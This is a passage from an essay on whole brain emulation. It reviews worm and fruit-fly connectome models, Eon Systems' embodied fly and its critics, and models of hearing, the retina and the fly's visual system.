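If wiring matters most, the worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate, because researchers have had its connectome since 1986. That first map was less complete than commonly believed. Asterisk describes it as a mosaic of five animals, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that a major gap had remained in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Some earlier researchers had filled the gap by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the others.

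### The first worm models

The map was good enough that modellers tried to simulate the worm. Around 2004 a team at Hiroshima University built a simulated worm that backed away when poked on the head. The team did not know how strong the worm's connections were, so it used a machine-learning algorithm to find strengths that produced the retreat. In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating". Many different sets of strengths would make a simulated worm back away, so the retreat is weak evidence that the algorithm found the real ones.

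OpenWorm's volunteers wanted behaviour to emerge from the worm's physiology instead. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe software that joins detailed neuron models to a soft body moving through fluid, with parts that researchers can replace as new data arrive. In 2015 Larson told CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal. Six years later the project still had no working simulation. But *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* gained updates within a week of publication, because Dalrymple and others had replied with a list of newer work and said that the field was improving.

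### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. A connectome lacks at least three kinds of information.

The first is the strength and sign of each connection, which Hayworth had already named as an obstacle. Even if we know the chemicals involved, we may not know whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but in a living worm it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule.

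The second is signalling outside synapses, which Seung had worried about. Neuropeptides can drift to any cell with a matching receptor, even if no synapse connects it to the sender.

The third is plasticity. A worm can learn to associate a certain temperature with food and then seek out that temperature. It grows no new neurons or connections in the process, so the existing connections must change in strength. A model with fixed synapses cannot learn this way, and a model with generic connection strengths does not represent any particular worm. In a 2014 follow-up, Kaufman suggested training two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, scanning both groups, and checking whether the simulated worms keep the difference. Passing this test would be much better evidence of emulation than lifelike movement.

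### The 2023 signal atlas

Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton have since measured how much of the worm's signalling its wiring explains (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still, switched on one neuron about every 30 seconds and filmed the responses of the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

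They then compared these responses with the predictions of a model built from the connectome. The model took its connection strengths from anatomy and its signs from gene activity, and it let signals travel along every direct or indirect route between two neurons. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly. But the model's R² was below zero, which means it predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than always guessing the average would have.

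Randi and colleagues next let a computer choose the best sign and strength for every wired connection, without adding new ones. The fit improved but remained poor. This suggests that better measurements of synaptic strength would not have made the model accurate, at least with such simple neurons. The group also tested mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides and certain other chemicals in the usual way. The mutants' responses matched the wiring better than normal worms' did, so signals outside synapses explain part of the mismatch. Some of these signals acted in less than a second, too fast to be modelled as slow background changes.

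The experiment was limited because the worms could not move and were less active than normal, and the same stimulation often had different effects from one trial to the next. Such variation makes even a correct model fit the data poorly. But the measured atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did, so it contains real information that the wiring diagram lacks.

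These results are compatible with Hanson's plan, which requires a scan with chemical detail as well as connections. Many of the fast signals between neurons with no wired connection ran between neurons that make a suitable peptide and its receptor, and a detailed enough scan could record both. But the atlas does show that an ordinary connectome and simple cell models would not be enough to emulate the worm.

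### Newer worm models and plans

In 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, a model worm brain connected to a soft body that wriggles towards food in simulated surroundings. According to *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, a model of this design reproduces the shapes of the neurons, the pattern of their synapses, the way signals travel and the mechanics of the muscles. The review suggests that such a model could replace some slow experiments on live worms.

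That seems optimistic for any experiment on the parts BAAIWorm omits. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, or 45 per cent, half of what Zanichelli and colleagues require for a whole brain. Its builders tuned the connection strengths until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those recorded in real worms. This is a better target than a single behaviour because it also constrains the model's inner workings. The strengths then stay fixed, so the model cannot learn, and it has no neuropeptides drifting between cells.

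*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) covers only a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. It stimulates these neurons one at a time in the model and compares the results with the Princeton atlas. With no stimulus, the model settled into a state that favoured forward movement, as other researchers had found for the worm's own network. A larger simulation in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still leaves out signalling outside synapses, which the paper gives as one reason why the simulation's groups of neurons differ from those in the atlas. Three years after the atlas appeared, modellers routinely cite it but don't yet include all its findings in their models.

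The main plans for emulating a complete worm start with collecting better data. Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding argue in The Transmitter that existing data sets are too small and come from different worms, so nobody can match one animal's molecules to its wiring and activity. They propose to stimulate neurons in a living worm, singly and in groups, record how all the others respond, and then map the same animal's molecules and connections. Researchers could build a working model from the measured responses alone. With the molecular map, they could also learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its molecules, the shortcut Schons needs for larger brains.

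The Asterisk essay proposes recording thousands of worms during many kinds of behaviour, then using software to search for equations that fit the data. It also sets a test that is stricter than most modellers use and that no published model meets. A simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real one would, and should keep behaving like a real worm as time passes.

### Turning a fly's connectome into a running model

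Fruit fly researchers got their first whole-brain connectome nearly forty years after worm researchers, but they were quicker to get useful predictions from it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons with about the simplest method available:

1. They took from the connectome the number of synapses, n_ij, that neuron j makes onto neuron i.
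2. Software had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases. This gave a sign, s_j, which is +1 if the neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them.
3. They set the strength of each connection to w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij. The constant W, the effect of a single synapse, was the only value they tuned.
4. They gave every neuron the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equation. In outline it is τ dv_i/dt = −(v_i − v_rest) + g_i, where v_i is the neuron's voltage, g_i is its recent input and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value. When v_i crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets, and each neuron downstream receives an input of the corresponding strength w.
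5. They stimulated chosen neurons and counted the spikes elsewhere. Without stimulation, the whole brain is silent.

The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same mix of strong and weak connections, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring.

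Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten also responded to sugar, and eight activated MN9. The model did less well on the five types that a fly needs for feeding. Silencing each type clearly weakened MN9's response for three of them and slightly weakened it for a fourth.

The best check of the model came from new experiments in which Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on one type of neuron at a time in specially bred flies. They tested 106 types from the brain's main feeding area and compared the flies' movements with what the model did when its matching neurons fired 50 times a second.

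| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted none | 4 types | 91 types |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types (95 per cent), but this overstates its skill, because always predicting "no" would have been correct for 92 (87 per cent). It is more informative that 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct (91 per cent) and that it identified 10 of the 14 types that do trigger proboscis extension. These results are impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but they depend on how strongly the neurons are stimulated. At 200 spikes a second, the model made five more false predictions of extension.

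The model also handled some combinations of tastes. Bitter signals suppressed its response to sugar, as they do in flies. For a less understood group of taste neurons, it predicted that they would discourage feeding but not stop a fly from eating when it tasted strong sugar, and experiments confirmed this. In a separate test on grooming, Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae. This activated a small set of neurons that make up the fly's known circuit for cleaning its antennae, and the model correctly reproduced how the circuit responds to different kinds of touch neuron.

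The model's mistakes are also informative. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting a second inhibitory neuron, which frees the neurons beyond it to fire. The model could not reproduce this because its neurons start out silent, so inhibiting them has no effect. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced. So in the fly, as in the worm, some of the missing behaviour seems to depend on chemicals that a wiring diagram does not show.

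A simple model may have worked better for the fly than for the worm partly because the tests differed. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a strong signal would reach one motor neuron. Randi and colleagues tested how strongly each neuron in the head would respond to each of the others, which is closer to what an emulation has to get right. The fly model might also do badly on that test, since Shiu and colleagues wrote that its absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

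Seung, who helped lead the mapping of the female fly's brain, is more enthusiastic. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, he calls papers like this one the start of "an entirely new field". His evidence includes work on the fly's visual system, though how well models of the senses perform is a separate question.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems gave this model a body. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg thanked Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg among many advisers, so two of the best-known forecasters of emulation have a connection to the company.

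Andregg did not explain how the 91 per cent was measured. It probably comes from the 10 correct predictions out of 11 in the proboscis experiment. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* repeats a 95 per cent figure for the model without a body, which matches the 101 out of 106. If these are the sources, both figures describe one movement of the mouthparts, and neither measures how accurately the embodied fly walks, turns or grooms.

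The company published a much more careful account two days later. In Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team describes its work as the integration of existing brain and body models. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physical model with 87 joints. Brain and body take turns in steps of 15 milliseconds:

1. Contact with virtual sugar or dust stimulates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
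2. The brain model calculates which neurons fire as a result.
3. The software reads a few "descending" neurons, the ones that carry commands from the brain towards the body. One pair of types steers, another type sets forward speed, and others start grooming. Feeding is read from MN9.
4. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a walking fly, turn those commands into leg movements. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

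In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off dust and then eats. The loop between the brain model and the body is real, but the brain model has a small part in it. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the team used only a handful, setting by hand how much a given neuron's firing should turn the body. The imitation-trained controllers moved the legs because the connectome covered only the brain and not the nerve cord, which contains a fly's own leg circuits. Eon Systems reasonably compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine, but an emulation of the car would have to include the engine.

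Vision contributed even less. A published model of the visual system fed signals into the brain, but they barely affected behaviour, and the team called them "somewhat 'decorative'". The simulated fly could not learn, and it largely lacked hunger, arousal and recent experience, which change how a real fly responds to the same taste. The team wrote that its results should not yet count as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

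Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues published a pointed reply. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they attached a simulation of the worm's connectome to a digital fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train another network to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's leg muscles. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Lifelike walking therefore shows very little about a simulated brain if a trained network connects that brain to the muscles.

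Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia research campus, said any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether its model did better than a random network would. Philip Shiu, who built the original brain model and now leads engineering at Eon, accepted that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

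The criticism applies more strongly to the walking than to the choice of action. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas the company describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. On either account, training supplied the gait. But shuffling the wiring almost always destroyed the feeding response in the 2024 model, so the connectome seems to influence when the fly eats. Running the whole embodied fly with shuffled wiring would show how much else the connectome contributes. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends this kind of control, which would require few resources.

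### The nerve cord arrives

Later in 2026, a new connectome filled the largest anatomical gap in Eon's fly. Published in *Nature* on 8 June, it covers the fly's entire nervous system and traces how that system interacts with the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. It suggests that many local circuits share the control of behaviour, which is a problem for any model that reads a few commands from the brain and ignores everything below the neck.

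In September a second team published a connectome of the complete central nervous system of a male fly, with the brain and nerve cord still joined. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), and was published in *Cell*, according to 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report. Fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons in the male's brain are specific to males or differ in form from the female's, but these are well connected, so 12 per cent of the brain's neurons show differences in wiring. Most of the differences are in regions that handle decisions, while sensory and motor neurons are largely the same in both sexes.

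Modellers can use the male and female maps for an unusually good test. Male and female flies respond differently to the same stimuli, so models built from the two maps should reproduce those differences without being trained to. If they did, that would be strong evidence that the wiring itself produces the behaviour.

The male map took 44 person-years of labour, or about 32 minutes per neuron at 2,000 hours a year. The earlier female brain took 33 person-years, or about 28 minutes per neuron. The two totals may not cover exactly the same tasks, but they do not yet show the steep fall in proofreading time that forecasts of mid-century human emulation require.

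Modellers have already used maps of the nerve cord to replace some of what Eon's trained controllers did. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg-controlling circuits and stimulated descending neurons to see which ones made the legs' motor neurons fire rhythmically. DNg100, already known as a command neuron for walking, had the strongest effect. The team then removed neurons from the simulation until they had a minimal circuit that still produced a rhythm, consisting of one inhibitory and two excitatory neurons. Nobody had previously known the circuit behind walking rhythm in any animal.

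In November, Mason McGill of Janelia presented a model with a more complete body. His team linked each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals inward. When the team prompted the fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons became active in a pattern resembling recordings from live flies. Activating the same artificial neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. Xu reports that the team uses machine learning to fill in what the connectome leaves out, so Brunton's warning still applies. But a model is much less likely to match recorded neurons by accident than to produce a plausible walk, and the sphinx showed no such match.

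### Flies playing video games

The male map is free to download, and within days programmers were posting videos of "fly brains" playing games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes two of them. Alex Wormuth connected the full map to the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulated sensory neurons, and neural activity worked the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons, in the hope that the fly would learn. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls.

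The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and concluded, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that most of those he could inspect do not show a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's own circuits. The maker of one demonstration, in which a fly appears to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it was overtrained on a single song and failed on others. It barely used what was on the screen, so it had more or less memorised a sequence of moves.

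Other projects put a flexible, trainable network between the fly's neurons and the controls. This network can learn the game by itself and uses the neurons only as a source of varied signals, much as Brunton's fly used the worm. Some programmers instead trained the connectome's connection strengths to suit the game, which keeps the fly's wiring pattern but replaces its original strengths. Mineault thinks the connectome is then "beside the point".

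The programmers took these shortcuts because the map does not contain enough information to run the loop without them. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes or what electrical properties the cells have. Small errors in these values can matter at every step between eye and leg. Mineault considers running a full loop through an unaltered connectome a problem for researchers, though he thinks some of the more careful amateur experiments may produce real science.

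One hobby project did include feedback from a moving body. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a webcam that feeds a model of all 166,700 neurons, whose output drives a small walking machine. Motion sensors on the machine send signals back to the model's senses of balance and leg position, feedback that the Doom and Mario projects lack. The maker used the neuron settings from Shiu and colleagues, but wrote the rules that translate camera images into neural signals and leg-neuron activity into motor speeds, so the system is still not a full emulation of a fly.

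The model is better evidence about computing. It ran at 1.46 times real-time speed on an ordinary gaming graphics card. A home computer can now simulate a nervous system larger than an ant's brain at this level of detail.

### Fish, bees and ants

Larval zebrafish have an advantage over flies and worms because the Harvard, Janelia and Google team has obtained both activity recordings and an electron-microscope scan from the same fish, whereas the female and male fly maps came from animals whose neurons nobody had recorded. Other groups have begun to image neurons' voltage, a faster and more direct signal than calcium, across the whole fish brain. Researchers have used such recordings to predict activity but have not produced a zebrafish emulation.

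Research on ants and bees is further behind. Complete connectomes exist for only a few laboratory species, which do not include ants or bees. For ants, researchers have cell counts, catalogues of the genes active in different brain cells, and the reference brain that Rockefeller University made for the clonal raider ant. That reference maps the brain's regions but not the connections between its neurons.

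Modellers have worked on parts of these brains. Barbara Webb's group at the University of Edinburgh modelled the mushroom body, an insect's main centre for learning, as a store of the views a desert ant sees along its route. The group and colleagues elsewhere also modelled how a bee's navigation centre could keep track of the direction home. The bee model drew on anatomy and recordings from real bees, but the ant model used random connections into the mushroom body because nobody had mapped the real ones. The ant model's synapses did change with experience, so it could learn a route. The models of whole fly brains cannot do this because their synapses are fixed.

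An ant emulation would need a proofread connectome, cell models that account for an ant's neuropeptides and learning, and recordings of many neurons in behaving ants to check the result. The connectome is feasible now. At half an hour per neuron, a harvester ant's 90,000 brain cells would take about 22 person-years to proofread, half the labour that went into the male fly connectome. Nobody has done it, mainly because fly researchers have better genetic tools and a much larger community to share the work.

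### Whether the objection still stands

None of the published models is an emulation by the standards that Sandberg and Bostrom or Zanichelli and colleagues set.

| Model | Neurons | Connection strengths | Learning | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 of 302 | Tuned to match recordings | None | Simulated soft body |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly | 127,400 | Synapse counts times one constant | None | None |
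| Eon's fly | About 140,000 | As in Shiu and colleagues' model | None | Simulated, with pre-trained controllers |

The fly models come closest to emulation. Their spikes travel along a real fly's connections, so they reproduce some of the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. The 2024 model contains 91 per cent of the neurons that researchers traced in the female brain, just enough to count as a whole brain if the tracing missed few cells. But it treats thousands of cell types as identical and has no plasticity, so it falls below the baseline for a minimal emulation. Eon's fly adds a body but has the same two problems. McGill's model may be better, and other laboratories can test it once his team releases it.

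Levitin's objection is still literally true, because ten years later nobody has emulated an ant or any other animal. But it is now weaker evidence that human emulation must be more than a century away. In 2016 nobody could scan an insect's whole brain, trace every neuron and run the result. Researchers have now done all of that for a brain at least as large as an ant's, so two of Hanson's three technologies exist at insect scale. I think this partly answers the objection.

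The unanswered part concerns the third technology, cell models. Work on the worm has shown for decades that a wiring diagram does not supply these models, and the newest fly models still use generic textbook neurons or fill the gaps by training. Hanson addressed this point in 2016, when he said that researchers had already modelled the cells of the eyes and ears.

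## How well the senses have been modelled

Hanson was right that engineers have built devices that do some of the work of eyes and ears. These devices are replacements, which take over part of a sense organ's job without necessarily copying any of its cells, and the brain has to cope with the difference. Models that predict what individual cells will do are more relevant to emulation. Most of these are simulations, because they match the cells' outputs without copying how the cells produce them. One model of the fly's visual system comes close to an emulation, because it uses the fly's own wiring.

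### Hearing through 22 electrodes

Sound makes a membrane vibrate inside the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear. High notes shake the membrane most near the entrance to the coil, and low notes near its tip. In a healthy human ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn this movement into signals, some 12,000 outer hair cells amplify it, and roughly 30,000 nerve fibres carry the signals to the brain. Most people who need a cochlear implant have lost hair cells but still have many working fibres, which the implant stimulates directly:

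1. A microphone picks up the sound, and a processor splits it into about 12 to 22 frequency bands.
2. The processor tracks how loud each band is from moment to moment and discards most of the faster vibrations within it.
3. It squeezes these changes in loudness into the narrow range of currents between what the user can just hear and what feels too loud.
4. It sends pulses of matching strength to an electrode at the right place along the cochlea. The electrodes usually take turns, so that their currents don't add up.

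Even in a cochlear implant with 22 electrodes, each electrode has to stimulate more than a thousand nerve fibres. Current also spreads through the fluid in the cochlea, so neighbouring electrodes excite many of the same fibres. In many tests, users' understanding of speech stops improving once about eight electrodes are active.

Even so, most adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak can follow a conversation in a quiet room with an implant, and many can use a telephone. They do much worse in a noisy restaurant, and worse still with music. Many can't tell which of two notes is higher unless they are several semitones apart. With an implant, Levitin would hear the rhythm of his Stephen Stills guitar passage but much less of the tune.

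Cochlear implants work with so few electrodes partly because people can understand speech even when much of its detail is missing. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues split speech into a few frequency bands and replaced the sound in each band with noise that rose and fell in loudness as the original had. Listeners with normal hearing could understand simple sentences from only three or four bands.

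The listener's brain has to learn to interpret the implant's signal. New users often describe voices as robotic or squeaky, and their understanding usually improves over several months. Children born deaf generally learn spoken language better if they receive an implant early, while the brain's hearing areas are still developing.

An emulated brain might adapt to a crude artificial ear in the same way, which would make it easier to give the emulation senses. But there would be no healthy brain to compensate for errors in the emulation itself.

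Models of the healthy ear support Hanson better. Hearing researchers often use one by Muhammad Zilany, Ian Bruce and Laurel Carney, which has separate stages for the middle ear, the vibrating membrane, the inner hair cell, its synapse and the nerve fibre. It turns a sound into a realistic series of spikes. But its builders chose equations that fitted recordings from animals' nerve fibres rather than deriving them from the hair cells' molecules, so it is a simulation whose stages follow the anatomy.

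### Seeing through 378 pixels

Retinal implants are further behind. The best recent results come from PRIMA, a two-millimetre chip for people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. A camera on the patient's glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the image to the chip as near-infrared light. The chip's 378 pixels turn that light into currents that stimulate surviving retinal cells. In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could read at least two more lines of an eye chart, partly because of the glasses' zoom.

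A healthy retina has about 100 million photoreceptors, the cells that detect light. The PRIMA implant replaces a small patch of them, and the patient's own neurons do the rest of the processing. The implant is useful, but it doesn't test whether anybody can model those neurons.

### Scoring a model against noisy cells

To test a model of a sensory neuron, researchers show an animal pictures or video that they left out of the model's training and compare the neuron's responses with the model's predictions. A perfect score is impossible because the neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus. Many studies therefore report the share of explainable variance, the proportion of the repeatable part of the response that the model predicts.

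Suppose a neuron's response to a video has a variance of 10 units, of which 4 come from the video and 6 from everything else. A model given only the video can predict at most 4 units. If it predicts 3, it has explained 30 per cent of all the variance but 75 per cent of the explainable variance. Averaging the responses to ten showings cuts the other 6 units to 0.6, so the same model explains 3 of 4.6 units, or about 65 per cent. Some studies instead report the correlation between prediction and response, which in this example is the square root of the share explained.

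| How researchers score the same model | Share of variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Against a single showing | 30% | 0.55 |
| Against the average of ten showings | 65% | 0.81 |
| After correcting for noise | 75% | 0.87 |

The choice of score makes a large difference in real data. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tests a model on 36 retinal cells with natural scenes shown ten times. The median correlation with the averaged responses was 0.42, or 0.60 after a correction for noise. Squaring 0.60 shows that the model accounted for 36 per cent of the explainable variance.

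The correction for noise is fair to a model of a sense organ, but it leaves out something an emulation would need. Some of the "noise" in the brain is activity that the animal itself produces when it moves, loses interest or expects something to happen. A model can score 100 per cent without reproducing any of this activity, but an emulation would have to generate it.

### The retina

The retina contains several layers of neurons as well as photoreceptors, and it is part of the central nervous system, so it is a much better test of Hanson's claim than an implant. Photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Two other classes of neuron, horizontal and amacrine cells, adjust these signals along the way. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, counts about 100 types of retinal neuron, including about 40 types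 of ganglion cell. He argues that retinal science has reached "a remarkable state of completion", because one fairly simple model accounts for most of what the ganglion cells do:

1. Each bipolar cell i adds up the light S over a small area and a short time, using a set of weights K_i. Its signal is B_i = Σ K_i × S.
2. The synapse passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. This step, called rectification, is N(B_i) = max(0, B_i) in its simplest form.
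3. The ganglion cell adds up what it receives from its bipolar cells, G = Σ w_i × N(B_i), and G sets how fast it fires.

Much of the model's power comes from the second step, rectification. If a pattern of fine stripes shifts, one bipolar cell's signal might rise by 1 while its neighbour's falls by 1. Simple addition would give the ganglion cell 1 − 1 = 0, so it would not respond to the change. With rectification, it receives 1 + 0 = 1 and fires. Some ganglion cells in cats behave this way.

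With other settings, and inhibition from amacrine cells where needed, the same equations produce cells that respond to movement in only one direction, or to an object that moves differently from its background. Meister notes that most of this works when each neuron is treated as a single point, although some retinal neurons carry different signals in different branches. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to emulate a brain without modelling every branch.

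He also explains why the retina was easier to understand than almost any other part of the nervous system. Its inputs and outputs are clearly defined. Researchers can keep it working in a dish and stimulate every input cell by shining a pattern of light on the retina. Few brain regions have any of these advantages.

Meister's equations explain each effect with settings chosen for it, but an emulation needs one model that handles whatever the eye sees. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, came closer with a three-layer neural network. They showed salamander retinas 50 minutes of natural images, jittered to imitate eye movements, and trained the network to predict the ganglion cells' firing. On a separate minute of images, its predictions were almost as accurate as the cells' variability allowed. A linear-nonlinear model,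 which has only one filter followed by a threshold, did much worse. *Modeling responses of macaque and human retinal ganglion cells to natural images* reports a similar advantage for deep networks in monkey and human retinas.

The network resembled the retina in its inner workings as well as its output. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared its hidden units with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells recorded in other experiments on different retinas. They matched each cell to the most similar of the network's 16 types of unit. These matches were about as close as the best matches between two real cells, even though the network had never been trained on recordings of such cells.

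But a network can match the retina's output and still mislead researchers about the mechanism. If a light flashes regularly and then skips a beat, some ganglion cells fire when the missing flash was due. The network did this too. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) recounts how researchers examined the internal structure of a similar network and speculated that the effect came from bipolar cells with different timings. Later work showed that the key component was instead an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use.

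Retina models also predict poorly under conditions they weren't trained on. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation*, a 2024 preprint, tested simple models and deep networks on white noise (random flickering squares) and on natural films. No type of model trained on one could accurately predict responses to the other. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial adaptation of primate retinal ganglion cells between artificial and natural stimuli*, found one reason in the retinas of marmosets, which are small monkeys. The ganglion cells adapted to the change in stimulus, but the models' filters stayed the same. During films, one type of ganglion cell gathered light from a larger area than during white noise, and light from the surrounding area suppressed all four types they studied more strongly.

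Copying more of the biology can improve a model's predictions. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks* describes a deep network with an added layer that reproduces how photoreceptors adjust to light. When light levels changed a great deal, this network predicted the responses of primate and rat ganglion cells better than a standard network did. Slower changes are harder to capture. The salamander network could reproduce only effects shorter than 400 milliseconds, while Meister writes that the retina's responses can vary over periods of up to a day.

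### The fly's visual system

The salamander network learned its connections from recordings of neurons. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) built a model without any recordings, taking the connections from electron-microscope maps of the fly's optic lobe, which does roughly the work of a mammal's retina. Two members of the team, Srinivas Turaga and Mason McGill, have since worked on the embodied fly model that McGill presented in November 2026.

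The model covers the pathways that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The optic lobe repeats almost the same circuit for each facet of the eye, so the researchers assembled one standard circuit from two partial maps and copied it 721 times. They used the maps to determine which neurons connect and how many synapses each connection has, and earlier measurements of the cells' signalling molecules to determine which connections excite and which inhibit.

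This left 734 unknown numbers. Each cell type needed a resting voltage and a reaction speed, and each kind of connection, such as the one from type Mi1 to type T4, needed a strength per synapse. Shiu and colleagues, in their later model of the whole fly brain, used a single strength for every synapse. Lappalainen and colleagues instead set the numbers by training the model on a task. They fed scenes from an animated film to its photoreceptors and adjusted the numbers until a small extra network could estimate from the neurons' activity how the image was moving. The extra network received the activity from only one moment at a time, so the fly circuit itself had to compare moments.

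The team trained 50 versions of the model and checked the ten that performed best against 26 published studies of real fly neurons. For 32 cell types, experiments had already shown whether the cell prefers light to get brighter or darker. Together, the ten versions predicted all 32 preferences correctly, and the best single version predicted 30. The ten versions also correctly predicted that T4 detects the motion of bright edges and T5 the motion of dark ones, and that the neurons feeding them do not detect motion on their own. One clear error was the prediction that Tm4 would respond to a flash of light with a rise in voltage.

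By removing some of the information, the researchers could see what the wiring and the training each contributed.

| Information given to the model | Brighter or darker? | Motion detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on the task | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random settings | Accurate | Poor |
| Neuron-to-neuron connections and their signs but no synapse counts, trained | Accurate | Finds the motion detectors but not their preferred directions |
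| Only which cell types connect, trained | Poor | Poor |

The wiring and the task together still did not fully determine how the model's neurons behaved. In real flies, the T4c neuron responds to upward motion. Across the 50 versions of the model, it preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and had no preference in a third group. The versions with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the task, but their score of 5.297 was barely better than the 5.316 of those with a downward preference. A recording from one T4c neuron would easily distinguish the groups, and would also show which versions have the right settings for two of the cell types that send it input.

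This model comes closer to emulation than any other described here, because its neurons correspond to real ones and it predicts activity that nobody trained it to match. But it represents an average patch of fly eye rather than one from a particular fly, and it leaves out electrical synapses, neuromodulation and learning. The method also needs a task to train the model on. Everybody agrees that these neurons detect motion, but it is much harder to say what a model of a region that stores memories should be trained to do.

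The 26 studies were also in print before the team designed its model, so new predictions are a stricter test. The team predicted the light preferences of 33 further cell types and suggested that five types called TmY might detect the motion of bright edges. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) added predictions from wiring alone, including that six other cell types in the optic lobe help the fly see shapes. If experiments confirm most of these predictions, wiring will look far more informative than the evidence from the worm suggests.

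Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when their approach should work. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies on the same task using only the originals' wiring. The correlation between activity in the copies and the originals was 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10 per cent of its possible partners, but 0.38 at 80 per cent. Adding even rough measurements of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. Real brains have sparse connections, so this favours emulation, although digit-recognising networks are much simpler than brains.

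### Digital twins of the mouse's visual cortex

Nobody has a complete wiring map of the mammalian visual cortex, so researchers rely mostly on digital twins, models trained on recordings to predict how particular neurons will respond to new stimuli. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the usual design, in which a shared "core" network extracts features from an image and a separate "readout" for each neuron weighs those features to predict its response.

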